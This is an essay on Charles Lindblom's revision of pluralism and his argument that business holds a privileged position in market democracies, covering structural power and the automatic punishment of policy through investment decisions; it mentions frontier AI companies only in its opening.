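# The privileged position of business: Lindblom's revision of pluralism and its application to frontier AI companies

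## What Lindblom first believed and why he changed his mind

In the 1970s, Charles E. Lindblom (1917–2018), who taught economics and political science at Yale University, argued that business holds a privileged position in democracies with market economies. He reasoned that officials must meet the needs of business because jobs, growth and production depend on private investment, which governments can encourage but cannot order. Political scientists have disputed this claim ever since. The same question now arises about frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments increasingly want what these firms build.

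Lindblom arrived at his claim about the privileged position of business by revising pluralism, a theory he had helped build. Much of his later argument is easier to follow if one knows what he first believed and how much of it he kept.

### Pluralism after the war

Pluralists hold that many competing groups share power in a democracy and that none of them dominates across issues. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, traced the idea's European roots to Harold Laski and other early twentieth-century writers who attacked the doctrine of a single sovereign state. In the United States, pluralism also served as an answer to Marx. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, a class-analysis critique of pluralism, cited Arthur Bentley, who argued in 1908 that race, religion, language and much else divide Americans in so many ways that no single division, including class, can explain their politics.

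Lindblom and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (Dahl and Lindblom 1953), which gave postwar pluralism much of its vocabulary. They dismissed the quarrel between capitalism and socialism as a choice between "mythical grand alternatives". They thought the real choices were among particular social techniques, such as food stamps, zoning, collective bargaining and the corporation itself. They drew a scale from unregulated private enterprise to a post office run as a government department, and placed dozens of arrangements in between. One of their examples was the companies that worked under contract for the Atomic Energy Commission. These companies had given up profit in the ordinary sense and independent decisions about investment, but kept much of the initiative. In 1953 Dahl and Lindblom treated this arrangement as one more useful invention, but control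 over investment later became central to Lindblom's argument about business.

Dahl and Lindblom wanted to separate democracy as an ideal from the imperfect governments called democracies, so their 1953 book revived an obsolete word, polyarchy, for the real governments. A government counted as a polyarchy if ordinary people exercised a relatively high degree of control over their leaders. Dahl later listed the institutions that make such control possible, including near-universal suffrage, fair elections, free expression, competing sources of information and the freedom to form independent organisations. Polyarchy also needed what the book called social pluralism, a diversity of organisations with a good deal of autonomy from one another. Unions, churches, firms and parties that do not answer to the state can check it and each other.

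Dahl supplied the best-known evidence that power is dispersed. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that largely different people were influential in each. He did not claim that they were equals. The pluralist position, as Manley summarises it, was that inequalities are "noncumulative": most people have some political resource, whether votes, money, numbers or expertise, and no single resource is enough to win everywhere. By 1967 pluralism had become a defence of American government as well as a description of it. In a textbook that year, Dahl argued that a system with many centres of power restrains coercion and settles conflicts peacefully, to the benefit of most of the parties.

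### Muddling through, and who looks after the rest

Lindblom's own contribution was to explain how policy gets made under these conditions. His account is known as incrementalism, which means making policy in small steps, with trial, error and revision, instead of by comprehensive plan. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, illustrated it with an administrator who has to deal with inflation. The textbook procedure would have this official rank every relevant value (full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings, no stock market crash), decide how much of one to trade for another, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of prices. Nobody can do this, so a real administrator picks a modest goal such as level prices, keeps perhaps one other goal in view, compares a few options close to existing policy, and expects to come back and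 adjust. The article became one of the most famous in its field; Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, counted more than 40 anthologies that had reprinted it.

This was partly an argument about the limits of the human mind. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, a chapter on the federal budget, Lindblom (1961) pointed to a budget document of 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings behind it, and doubted that any person or committee could master the comparisons it called for. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps only partly, because somebody then has to coordinate them and each acquires goals of its own. The chapter also argued that legislators can agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. One legislator may see a tax cut as an end in itself and another as a means to full employment, and both can vote for the same bill as long as nobody insists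 that they first agree on why.

One worry is that an official who ignores most values will damage some of them. In the section of the 1959 article headed *Relevance as Well as Realism*, Lindblom replied that somebody else will be looking after those values: "Almost every interest has its watchdog." A watchdog can repair damage that another agency has done, or anticipate and prevent it. Small steps help with both, since each party can guess what the others are likely to do next.

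In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Lindblom turned this into a general theory of what he called partisan mutual adjustment, in which parties with different aims bargain and adapt to one another without a central coordinator. Wikisum's *Lindblom*, an archived set of notes on the book compiled by graduate students, illustrates the idea with people passing on foot, who each step to the right without anyone directing them. Lindblom had already given a weightier example in 1959, when he observed that no part of the American government takes an overview of the distribution of income, yet a policy on it emerges from the dealings of farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and a range of agencies. A problem that one of them neglects becomes central for another.

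This favourable picture assumes that everyone whose interests are affected can influence the outcome, and that no party has a standing advantage over the rest. If a truck replaces one of the two pedestrians, they still avoid colliding, but the pedestrian does all of the adjusting. Mutual adjustment is therefore enough to secure coordination, but it secures fair regard for everyone's interests only if the parties are at least roughly matched.

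Lindblom partly saw this in 1959, when he wrote that he was not claiming that every interest had a sufficiently powerful watchdog. Dahl later called it absurd to suppose that pluralists had ever thought all interests could defend themselves equally well. Manley accepts the disclaimer but answers that it does not solve the theory's problem, because pluralists still need some rough balance among groups and have never said how rough that balance can be. That seems right, because a theory that tolerates any amount of inequality between groups would no longer differ from the theories of elite rule that pluralists set out to refute.

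### The 1976 preface

In a long preface to the 1976 reissue of *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, Dahl and Lindblom retracted much of what they had believed.

One concerned inequality in general. They now wrote that wealth and income, along with the education, status and access that tend to go with them, are resources for influencing other people, so unequal wealth means unequal influence over government. *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (Pierson, 2015) quotes at length a passage in which they called the American distribution of these resources a major obstacle to political equality. They wanted wealth and income redistributed.

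The other concerned business. They had made "a continuing error in social science" by treating businessmen and business groups as if they played the same role as other interest groups. Business played a "qualitatively different" and much more powerful role. According to Manley, the preface describes government and business as directing the economy together. Major public decisions are left to the market, and government must induce firms to perform their functions because it cannot command them.

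The admission about business goes much further than the one about wealth. Pluralists can accept that rich groups win more often than poor ones by adjusting how unequal they think influence is. The remedies are familiar, such as limits on campaign money or help for groups that organise badly. If business differs in kind from other groups, those remedies miss much of the problem, because a government would still need business to invest even if all lobbying stopped.

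Political scientists now describe this difference as one between structural and instrumental power. Structural power is the influence a firm has because others depend on its economic decisions, whether or not it lobbies. Instrumental power is the influence a firm gains through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, campaigns and hiring former officials. Lindblom drew the distinction without using these terms. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's remark that an official need not be "bribed, duped, or pressured" into granting business a privileged position.

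This distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Pierson reports that researchers who looked for effects of donations and lobbying on votes in Congress have mostly found little, and he thinks they looked in the wrong places. Even if the researchers are right, their finding concerns only instrumental power. It doesn't show whether legislators had ruled out policies that might frighten off investment before any vote took place.

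The preface suggests why they changed their minds. It lists problems on which American government had remained "sluggish and feckless" despite decades of practice, starting with poverty and the lopsided distribution of income, then racial inequality, medical care, the public schools, rising prices, joblessness and relations between employers and workers. Manley's explanation of the shift adds the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and the forced retrenchment of the welfare state. The distribution of income must have been an awkward item for Lindblom in particular. In 1959 he had used it as an example of a policy that emerges from many interests adjusting to one another, but by their own account it had barely changed since 1953.

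As self-described pragmatists, they had also expected Americans to compare public and private enterprise on their merits and to choose somewhat more public enterprise. "We were wrong," they wrote. Americans seemed to them to have an "irrational commitment" to private ownership, and there had never been a serious public inquiry into the alternatives.

None of this proves that business was responsible. Poor schools and racial inequality have other possible causes, and Dahl and Lindblom themselves put much of the blame on public opinion. Manley thought this was too easy on the powerful. He pointed out that neither major party had ever offered voters a choice between capitalism and socialism, and that a well-known 1964 survey had found ordinary Americans more favourable to economic equality than their elites were. He wrote, "Where there are addicts, there are pushers." The preface is best read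 as a changed judgment about where power lies, with an outline of a reason that was developed into a full argument later.

### What he kept

Lindblom revised his view of pluralism quickly, in four works published between 1977 and 1982. *Politics and Markets* (1977) was his main statement of why business is not an ordinary interest group. In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), he asked whether mistakes that favour business are harder to correct than others. "The Market as Prison" (1982) described how investment decisions automatically punish policies. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, also published in 1982, he criticised the conventional pluralist model and urged his colleagues to bring radical theories "in from the cold", but he did not call those theories superior.

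Lindblom did not convert to socialism, though readers who start with his later works sometimes think he did. He still thought that central planners lack the knowledge, time and mental capacity to run an economy, and, according to Blokland, he spent his career looking for mixtures of market and political control suited to particular fields. He and Dahl also continued to support polyarchy and independent organisations. They wrote in the preface that, whatever the cure for inequality might be, it did not lie in hierarchy and "domination by an enlightened elite".

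They also continued to defend incrementalism, with some vigour. They argued that small steps are an intelligent response to societies that change slowly, not the cause of the slowness. A quick series of small changes can add up to a large one, and because each looks harmless, reformers can use them for "smuggling" reform into society.

Lindblom gave up the belief that business is one watchdog among many. He also stopped expecting polyarchy, left to its ordinary workings, to gradually reduce inequality, and he lost much of his confidence that mutual adjustment gives every interest its due. It is disputed whether a theory without these beliefs is still pluralist. Dahl and Lindblom believed that their criticism stayed within the pluralist framework, but Blokland disagrees in *Preface Modernization and its Political Consequences*.

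In their preface, Dahl and Lindblom call for "major structural reforms" and, a page later, defend small steps taken through existing institutions. Manley's harder question was why institutions as lopsided as they now described should produce those reforms. Their partial answer was that removing some of the veto powers that block change would allow incremental policy to work. But a group strong enough to veto reform can presumably also veto the removal of its veto, whether the removal is attempted gradually or all at once. How serious this problem is depends on where business gets its veto, which Dahl and Lindblom had only begun to explain in 1976.

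## Lindblom's argument that business is not an ordinary interest group

Lindblom supplied the missing explanation a year later in *Politics and Markets* (1977), a comparison of the world's political and economic systems. The political theorist Michael Walzer, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1978, took its central question to be why every liberal democracy also has a market economy, when it is easy enough to imagine a democracy that plans. Lindblom's answer starts from the work that market societies leave to private firms. The core of it is in chapter 13, "The Privileged Position of Business", and has five steps:

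1. Private firms make most of the decisions about jobs, prices, production and investment.
2. Everyone's welfare depends on these decisions, so firms perform public functions, much as officials do, although no voter chose the people who run them.
3. Governments cannot command firms to perform these functions. A government can forbid a company to build a factory in a nature reserve, but it cannot order the company to build one somewhere else. It has to offer inducements, meaning benefits that make the investment worthwhile.
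4. Voters blame the government when the economy does badly, and a depression or high inflation can bring a government down.
5. Officials therefore look after the needs of business without waiting for anyone to ask.

Churches and farm lobbies also want things from government, and may get them. But Lindblom thought officials see business leaders as people doing a job that the officials' own jobs depend on, so government "must often defer to business leadership".

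Lindblom argued, in Blokland's summary, that consumers have only a veto. This was his reply to an objection an economist might raise, that firms decide very little because consumers tell them what to make. Consumers can refuse to buy a product, but the producer takes the initiative, and advertising affects what they refuse. They have almost no say over where a plant goes, which technology it uses, how managers organise the work or what executives earn. Prices also don't determine whether a manager should aim for profit this year or in ten years. Lindblom concluded that, since firms don't base many of these choices on cost, giving the public some control over them would not necessarily make production more expensive.

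Lindblom thought businesses need more inducement than customers' money, and he considered the opposite view one of the great misunderstandings of economic theory. Governments in market economies have always supplied much more than customers do, including roads, commercial law, schools, tariffs, tax breaks and research. He was surely right about the history, but his list makes "inducement" a very broad category. Voters want roads and schools for their own reasons, so the fact that firms benefit from them is poor evidence of privilege, and a tax holiday for a single car maker is better evidence.

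Lindblom did not claim that business always wins. He wrote that businessmen "get a great deal", and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. He later argued that this punishment is automatic. In his account, government and business quarrel constantly, but not over private property or the market itself. In 1977 he had the impression that authority had been shifting slowly from business to government for decades.

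### Elections, lobbying and public opinion

Firms also lobby, and Lindblom argued that no other group does it as effectively. Companies can spend corporate funds on politics, while most citizens' groups must raise money from their members. Companies are already organised, with lawyers, accountants and publicists on the payroll. Their executives have easy access to officials because they already meet with them about permits, contracts and jobs. Lindblom observed that when an executive moves from discussing a new plant to discussing a bill, neither the executive nor the official may notice the change.

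Most pluralists could accept this part of the argument. Hart (2003) notes in *Companies in American National Politics* that scholars of interest groups have long agreed that business has an advantage in lobbying, and that research supporting this view goes back to the 1920s.

Lindblom's third claim, that business shapes what voters want, is more radical and less certain. Voters are supposed to control officials, who are supposed to control business. If business also shapes what voters want, control becomes circular, a problem Lindblom called "circularity". In his account, most of the pro-business message reaches people through news stories, films, speeches and conversation, with no visible business source. It seldom has to change anyone's mind because it confirms what they learned as children. Social class reinforces it, since people who hope to rise tend to adopt the opinions of those above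 them, including a belief in private enterprise and corporate autonomy.

Lindblom's main evidence for circularity was that voters in the polyarchies rarely demanded a more equal distribution of income, central planning or democratic control of companies, even though attitudes to sex, marriage and dress had changed enormously in the same years. He found it extraordinary that "masses of voters vote very much like their elites". Circularity also explained the "irrational commitment" to private ownership that he and Dahl had attributed to Americans in 1976 without saying where it came from.

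Lindblom said that this possible circularity needed serious investigation, but it has received rather little. *Beyond formal politics*, a recent article on business power and knowledge, argues that scholars' existing concepts of corporate power are of very little help in studying how corporations affect which issues people recognise as political problems.

In February 1978 the oil company Mobil bought space in *The New York Times* to complain that Lindblom, a Yale professor, held such views about business. According to Blokland, who interviewed Lindblom about it, the newspaper told Lindblom he could reply if he bought an advertisement too, which he could not afford. The story illustrates business's advantage in money, but it doesn't show whether Mobil's advertisement persuaded anybody.

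### Grand issues and secondary issues

The claim about opinion matters most for what Lindblom called the grand issues, which are private enterprise itself, corporate autonomy, the distribution of wealth and income, and close cooperation between business and government. He thought businesses tend to take the same position on these issues and benefit most when nobody raises them at all. Secondary issues, such as the level of a tariff or the strictness of a pollution standard, are those that remain once people take the grand ones as settled. Firms often disagree about these, and they often lose.

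This distinction allowed Lindblom to accept most of the evidence for pluralism but reject the pluralists' conclusion. Dahl's findings about schools, redevelopment and party nominations in New Haven could all be correct, because they concerned only secondary issues. Walzer stated the implication more bluntly than Lindblom did, writing that the study of interest groups had produced much important work but, taken as a whole, was "an elaborate way of missing the point".

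### The same dispute with and without a needed party

Lindblom had earlier defended partisan mutual adjustment by arguing that each interest has a watchdog and each party gives way a little. A hypothetical dispute over water shows how this process can go wrong.

Suppose that in a dry district a farmers' association wants groundwater for irrigation, a town wants it for new houses, and a conservation group wants it to save a wetland. A state agency proposes a limit on pumping. The farmers protest, and in doing so reveal that better equipment would save a good deal of water. The town agrees to build more slowly. The conservationists threaten to sue and get a guaranteed minimum water level for the wetland. The agency sets the limit for three years and promises to review it then. No one has decided whether houses matter more than wildlife, but each party has made the others consider something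 they would have ignored, and if the limit turns out badly, the losers will press for changes.

If a car company took the town's place and planned to hire 12,000 people in a region that badly needs work, the law and the agency would be the same. But the minister above the agency would know that a refusal might send the factory elsewhere, so the first draft of the limit would already set aside the company's water. The farmers and the conservationists would bargain over what was left. They would do nearly all of the adjusting, much of it before the first meeting and without the company saying anything.

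Once the meetings begin, the company sends its own hydrologists and lawyers, while the conservationists send a volunteer. As a result, the agency learns much more about the factory's needs than about the wetland's. Mutual adjustment is supposed to bring scattered knowledge into a decision, but here it mainly brings in knowledge that someone could pay to collect.

Public opinion has an effect even before the bargaining starts. If most residents already believe that jobs must come first, fewer of them will join the conservation group, and it will ask for less. Hardly anyone will ask whether a company should decide where 12,000 jobs go. That question has no watchdog, so the groups that are bargaining won't raise it.

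Something similar happened in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people, when Tesla built a car factory at Grünheide. Blokland describes the site as part of a water supply area in the hottest and driest region of Germany. In its first phase the factory was to use about as much water each year as a city of 40,000. The state government had provided for that amount but admitted it was unclear where water for later expansion would come from. Officials also had to provide new zoning plans, roads and a railway station two kilometres from the old one. The state's economics minister, a Social Democrat, posted admiring photographs of the building site.

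Tesla did not get everything it wanted, though. Residents and environmental groups used the planning procedures to oppose the factory, which should have begun production in July 2021. At the start of 2022 the company still had no final building permit, and the factory opened that March. The opponents had some success in delaying it, a secondary matter, but could not stop it. Blokland chose the case because it illustrates Lindblom's argument so well, and one would expect the argument to fit best where a poor region is trying to attract a famous investor.

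### Which steps could fail

Most of the steps in Lindblom's chain are empirical, and some are weaker than they look.

How much firms decide and how far governments can command them vary by country and industry. Skidelsky (1978), in *Preceptoral*, a sceptical review of the book, pointed out that governments had become enormous customers, and that the British government was already using its purchases to make firms keep to its pay guidelines. A government can threaten to stop buying from a company even if it cannot order the company to invest. Lindblom knew that purchases could be a means of control. McNaugher recounts that Lindblom's own remedies drew on the example of defence firms, which seemed willing to accept a high degree of government control in return for assured profits.

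The idea that firms perform public functions is partly a matter of definition. As a factual claim about dependence, it is true of business as a whole but not of most individual firms, since if one bakery closes, another will sell the bread. Hart argues that there is no such thing as "business", only a large number of companies active in national politics, each of which needs studying. His point exposes a gap in Lindblom's argument, because a government's general need for investment gives a particular firm leverage only if, as with Tesla in Brandenburg, the firm would be hard to replace or many others would leave with it.

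Voters may blame a recession on someone other than the government, which gives officials less to fear. The last step, that officials anticipate what business needs, is the hardest to test. One minister may drop a tax because she fears for investment, another because a donor telephoned, and a third because she never liked the tax. The public record looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require drafts, internal forecasts and memoirs, or a comparison between officials who depended on investment and officials who did not. In *Conspicuous Corporation*, Mitchell took up part of this task by examining how much business confidence matters to politicians and when the power of business breaks down.

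Lindblom's claim that business is privileged also depends on how it compares with other groups. Blokland quotes the British reviewer Cedric Sandford, who wrote in 1979 that Lindblom's judgement might seem odd to a contemporary Briton, because British unions appeared to control output and employment as much as business did. Skidelsky likewise thought business had a real veto in America but less of one in Europe.

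Some people blamed the unions for Britain's long stagnation. Lindblom wasn't sure they were right, but he argued that if they were, a market economy must need a large imbalance in favour of business to work at all. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared the resulting predicament to Catch-22, since democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when business doesn't.

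A country in which unions were strong, business lost a great deal and investment stayed healthy for a generation would be serious evidence against Lindblom's argument, even though weak and strong unions can both seem to confirm it. Britain in the 1970s doesn't settle the matter, because its stagnation may have had other causes. Blokland believes that later events vindicated Lindblom, because Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the position of the unions and membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to about 7.3 million in 2000. But that history shows a government siding with business after winning elections, and Lindblom's argument requires that any government in its place would have had to do the same.

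### Can anything refute the claim about grand issues?

Lindblom's claim about grand issues is harder to test. If nobody debates the distribution of wealth, Lindblom can say that business has kept it off the agenda, but people may also be content or care more about something else. If a debate does break out and business loses, a defender of Lindblom can reclassify the issue as secondary. Used this way, the distinction between grand and secondary issues fits any outcome, and the many business defeats that pluralists such as David Vogel later pointed to could never count against it.

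The claim becomes testable if one fixes the list of grand issues beforehand, but it then runs into difficulty, at least in its strongest form. Alan Wolfe, another reviewer whom Blokland quotes, pointed to the strikes and communist parties of Italy and France as evidence that capital could not do anything it wanted. Those parties put private ownership on the ballot. Lindblom could fairly reply that he had always thought Americans more conformist than Europeans, but that turns a general claim about polyarchies into one that holds more strongly in some countries than in others.

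He also seems to have believed that the circle was weakening. Walzer and Skidelsky both report that he argued class indoctrination was breaking down and groups were therefore demanding more from the economy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters demand very little.

Part of the problem is that Lindblom combined the claim that business shapes what people want with the claim that politics gives them no chance to vote for what they want. These claims need different evidence. The 1964 survey that Manley cited, in which ordinary Americans favoured economic equality more than their elites did, counts against the first claim and lends some support to the second. To establish the first, a researcher would have to show that people who hear more of the business message come to hold different views from similar people who hear less of it. To establish the second, a researcher need only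 compare what voters tell pollsters with what parties put in their programmes. The first claim has the least support of any in *Politics and Markets*, and the five steps of chapter 13 do not depend on it.

### Privilege, domination and democratic theory

Readers also disagreed about how radical the book was. Walzer thought the privilege was real but would not call it domination. He argued that business exercises its power piecemeal and remains subject to democratic control, even if voters rarely make that control effective. He traced the privilege to liberalism's virtues, since people had embraced markets out of a legitimate fear of being ruled from a single centre.

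Walzer nevertheless quoted with approval Lindblom's suggestion that polyarchy is tied to the market because it is undemocratic, though he left out Lindblom's hedges. As Manley quotes the book, Lindblom wrote that the "mere possibility" that business dominates polyarchy "opens up the paradoxical possibility" of such a tie. Walzer also found in the closing chapters the hint of a programme, a democratic market socialism in which workers would control their firms, and admitted that he advocated it himself.

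Anderson (1978), in *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, read the book more coolly, as an exercise in designing institutions. He also treated two arguments as logically distinct. The first is that corporate power creates a problem for liberal market societies. The second is the book's famous closing claim that the large private corporation fits oddly into democratic theory, or rather that "it does not fit". Anderson suspected that the second might matter more.

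On Manley's account, corporations do not fit in a democracy because they have disproportionate power and democracy requires some balance among groups. Dahl gave a different argument in 1982. He reasoned that people who must obey a city government ought to control it, and asked why this should not also apply to the government of a large company. This argument does not depend on companies having influence over legislators.

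The two arguments also imply different reforms. If workers elected the managers of every large firm, Dahl's objection would be much weaker, but the government would still need those firms to invest and still couldn't order them to. The minister would have the same reason to welcome a worker-owned car company that was choosing between Brandenburg and Poland.

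## How investment decisions punish policies automatically

In *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom argued that officials defer to business because they fear for jobs and growth. He explained how that fear stops reform in "The Market as Prison" (*The Journal of Politics*, 1982; later reprinted in *The Political Economy*, Ferguson and Rogers's reader on American public policy). Lindblom begins by asking how one would design a political and economic system that was highly resistant to change. A "fiendishly clever" design would make any attempt at change trigger a punishment, before anyone had considered whether the change was a good idea. He also considers two other designs. Institutions so good that nobody would want to alter them are too much to hope for, and a despot could forbid change, but some despots want more of it than their subjects do.

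Lindblom thought markets punish policies automatically, and he could find no similar mechanism in schools, churches, families or unions. When a government adopts a policy that lowers the profit firms expect, each firm reviews its own investment plans and cuts or postpones some. Unemployment rises, and the harm spreads to young people looking for a first job, farmers whose customers have less to spend, shareholders and other businesses. Voters then blame the officials in power, who back down or lose office, while the executives who made the decisions keep their jobs.

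Officials who expect all this may never propose the policy. *Structural Power without Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) makes this anticipation central to the definition of structural power. Lindblom gave the example of a chemical plant in his town that smelled bad and irritated people's eyes. The town and the state were both reluctant to stop this in case the plant moved to another state.

Lindblom did not think that this punishment prevented all reform. Businesses learn to live with some reforms, and governments often soften others with a compensating benefit, such as a tax break alongside a new pollution rule. These benefits add to the cost of reform, since the public is paying firms to accept the change as well as paying for the change itself.

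### Why it differs from a threat

Automatic punishment is the fall in investment and jobs that follows a policy that firms find unprofitable. Unlike a threat, it does not require anyone to intend it. Lindblom wrote that "simply minding one's own business" is enough to cause it. An executive who cancels an expansion because of a new rule may approve of the rule, may never have met a legislator, and may not know that other executives are cancelling too.

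Automatic punishment is more dependable than an organised boycott. If companies agreed to stop investing until a government dropped a policy, each would be tempted to break the agreement and take the profitable projects the others had given up. When the punishment is automatic, firms have no such temptation, because they abandon only the projects that are no longer profitable. Officials also have no one to bargain with, since no business leader can call off thousands of separate decisions.

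Lindblom compared this automatic punishment with what other discontented groups can do. Professors complain, and workers may slow down, but a gradual slowdown across the whole economy would be hard even to measure. Railway workers can paralyse traffic by following the rule book strictly, and strikes can hurt millions of people, but unions have to organise these actions and can use them only occasionally. They mostly use them to bargain over pay and conditions, and seldom to punish a change in the law.

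### Twenty food plants

Suppose, for example, that food companies plan twenty new plants in a small American state with a labour force of 400,000. Each plant will cost $50 million and employ 200 people. The companies' boards require a return of at least 10 per cent, or $5 million a year per plant, because their shareholders could earn that much elsewhere at similar risk. Each plant will earn its owners $5.5 million a year, a return of 11 per cent, so all twenty meet the requirement.

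The governor then proposes that every plant pay an independent laboratory to test its food for contamination. The tests cost $1 million a year per plant, so a plant's expected profit falls to $4.5 million and its return to 9 per cent. Twenty boards meet separately and reject the plants.

The state has lost $1 billion of investment and 4,000 jobs. It was counting on those jobs to replace others that were disappearing, so unemployment rises from 5 per cent to 6. Each plant and its workers would have paid $2 million a year in state taxes, so the budget is $40 million short. The plants would have opened within a year, and the governor faces an election in eighteen months. People whom the tests save from food poisoning will never know it, but the unemployment figures come out every month. She withdraws the proposal. Alternatively, her budget office works this out in advance and she never makes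 the proposal, in which case no company cancels anything and there is no public sign of the idea.

Existing food plants would probably stay open. Their owners cannot recover the $50 million by closing, so they would keep operating them as long as sales covered the running costs. The policy is therefore punished mainly through a drop in new investment.

If the tests cost only $250,000 a year, the return falls to 10.5 per cent and all twenty boards still approve. The owners together lose $5 million a year, and they may complain and lobby hard, but there is no automatic punishment. Lindblom overlooked this case when he wrote that any change business people dislike brings unemployment or a sluggish economy. They dislike any loss of profit, but they drop only the projects whose returns fall below the minimum.

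In practice, projects have different expected returns. If the twenty plants' returns were spread evenly between 10 and 14 per cent, the expensive tests would stop about ten of them and the cheap tests two or three. The size of the punishment therefore depends on how many projects have expected returns just above the minimum, which officials seldom know.

A costly rule can even raise investment. Suppose shoppers have avoided the state's food since a poisoning scandal. Compulsory tests, at the original cost of $1 million, win back enough of them to add $1.25 million to each plant's yearly profit. This raises the return above its level before the rule, to 11.5 per cent. A company that hired the laboratory on its own might not have gained much, because shoppers could not easily tell a careful producer from a careless one.

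### Does every system penalise bad policy?

Bad policies hurt people under any system, but a market can also penalise the attempt at reform. School reforms sometimes fail and leave matters worse, Lindblom wrote, and one can call that a punishment, but nothing built into schools penalises the attempt itself. In a market, the penalty can follow a good reform as easily as a bad one, and it can start while legislators are still debating, when nobody yet knows how the reform would turn out.

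The objection treats two separate losses in the example as one. The $1 million a year represents other work the laboratories could have done, which any society must give up if it wants its food tested. The 4,000 jobs are lost because the state depends on inducements to get plants built. A government that ran the food industry by command could avoid the second loss by ordering both the tests and the plants, though it would have many other problems, as Lindblom had argued for decades.

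An economist might still say that a plant that is profitable only without safety tests should not be built, and that the money will go to something more useful. This is a good answer if the new use is in the same state and the workers find other jobs quickly. If the money goes to another state, or the new jobs take three years to appear, the governor still loses the election. Lindblom seems right that the punishment is a poor guide to a policy's merits, because the punishment depends on profit, and a rule can lower profit either by wasting money or by making firms bear a cost they had been passing on to other people.

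Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, reads Lindblom's argument as describing a trade-off. He observes that no party proposes doubling the minimum wage overnight, because massive unemployment would outweigh the benefit. He concludes that a just society should push a reform through if its likely benefits exceed the likely punishment, and otherwise abandon it. This is sensible advice for a society, but officials facing an election have a reason to weigh the two differently, because jobs may disappear before they leave office and the benefits may come only afterward.

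Lindblom thought that public ownership of firms might make the punishment milder but would not end it, as Ferguson and Rogers summarise him. This follows from his account of inducement. If the state owned the twenty plants but told their managers to earn at least 10 per cent, the managers would turn down a 9 per cent project too. His criticism was of the market, whoever owns the firms. This distinguishes his argument from those of class analysts such as Fred Block, and from Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein's later formal model of the state's dependence on capital.

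### What the mechanism needs

Lindblom presented automatic punishment as a general feature of markets, but his account depends on five conditions. Later researchers have found that business power varies with such conditions.

Investment decisions punish a policy automatically only if investment is sensitive to that policy. It is not sensitive in the 10.5 per cent case, nor to any rule that costs a firm little relative to its profits or mainly affects existing plants.

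This punishment also depends on investors having alternatives. The boards insist on 10 per cent only because their shareholders can get it elsewhere. If every state required the tests at once, a food company could not avoid them by moving to another state, and some owners might settle for 9 per cent. But they could also build abroad, buy bonds or wait, so removing one alternative is rarely enough. Farrelly applies this point to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which starts from a closed society, and argues that the inducements a government has to offer are very different once industry can leave.

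The harm must be visible, and Lindblom may have overstated how often it is. People do notice a general slump, as he said. But a company that quietly drops an expansion lays nobody off, and the people it would have hired do not know they have lost anything. A closure, or the cancellation of a plant that a governor has already announced, is much easier to see.

For the punishment to work, blame has to reach the officials who control the policy. Judges and independent regulators do not run for office, so unemployment threatens them less directly, though elected officials can rein them in. Lindblom's example was the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. He wrote that Congress and the president had crippled it for fear that effective regulation of monopoly would discourage investment. But trade associations had also lobbied hard against the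 commission, and we cannot tell from the restrictions alone which pressure mattered more. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson warn against concluding that business caused an outcome merely because business wanted it.

Finally, the harm must come soon enough to influence the official's decision. Lindblom described the punishment as swift, and a board can cancel a project in an afternoon, but the loss of jobs usually takes longer. If the food plants had needed three years to build, most of their jobs would not have been due until after the governor's election, and she might have risked the tests. A fast punishment is especially effective when a policy's benefits are slow to arrive.

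Officials who try to anticipate the punishment also usually don't know a firm's minimum return, although the firm does. In the 10.5 per cent case, the food companies would have an incentive to claim that the tests would cut their return to 9 per cent. Lindblom wrote that business people often predict disaster from regulations they know they can accept. When the car maker Chrysler asked the government for help, it blamed environmental rules for most of its financial troubles, which Lindblom thought was almost certainly untrue.

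If a governor believes firms that are bluffing about cutting investment, she will back down just as she would if investment had really fallen. The firms have then influenced her by talking to her, which is instrumental power, but the talk works only because a fall in investment is plausible. *Structural Power, Information Asymmetry and Public Policy* (Bernhagen and Bräuninger, 2003) therefore does not make the usual choice between economic dependence and political action as explanations of business influence. It treats lobbying as a signal from a better-informed party and uses a formal model to predict when elected officials will change their pledges to suit business.

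### Why a fall in share prices is different

When a government announces a new rule, share prices often move first, but a fall is not necessarily the start of the punishment. Investors buy shares in an existing company from each other, so the company receives nothing from the sale, and a lower price does not by itself cancel a project.

The food plants show that a policy can lower share prices without reducing investment. Investors who want a 10 per cent return will pay about $55 million for a plant that they expect to earn $5.5 million a year indefinitely. The cheap tests reduce its earnings to $5.25 million and its value to $52.5 million, so shares in a company that owns such plants fall by about 4.5 per cent. A new plant is still worth building, though, because it costs only $50 million. The expensive tests reduce a plant's value to $45 million and share prices by about 18 per cent, and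 no sensible board will spend $50 million on a plant worth $45 million.

Share prices and investment can move in opposite directions. A rule that kept new companies out of the food business would probably raise the share prices of existing ones, but fewer companies would build plants.

Falling share prices can eventually reduce investment, because a company that pays for its projects by issuing new shares must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. They may also frighten officials who take them as a forecast. But testing whether a policy set off automatic punishment requires looking at firms' spending and hiring, ideally alongside that of similar firms the policy did not affect.

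### How the punishment confines thought

Lindblom ended the article by discussing how this affects people's ideas. If reforms of business reliably cause unemployment, people learn to avoid such reforms and eventually stop thinking of them as possibilities. They come to treat the market as fixed and ask only which policies are compatible with it. He thought this had happened to social scientists as well as voters, and that his colleagues dismissed the subject as an embarrassment.

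In 1977, Lindblom had explained the silence on grand issues differently, arguing that pro-business messages shape what voters want. This later explanation requires no messages, because people draw the lesson from experience. It is simpler but just as hard to test.

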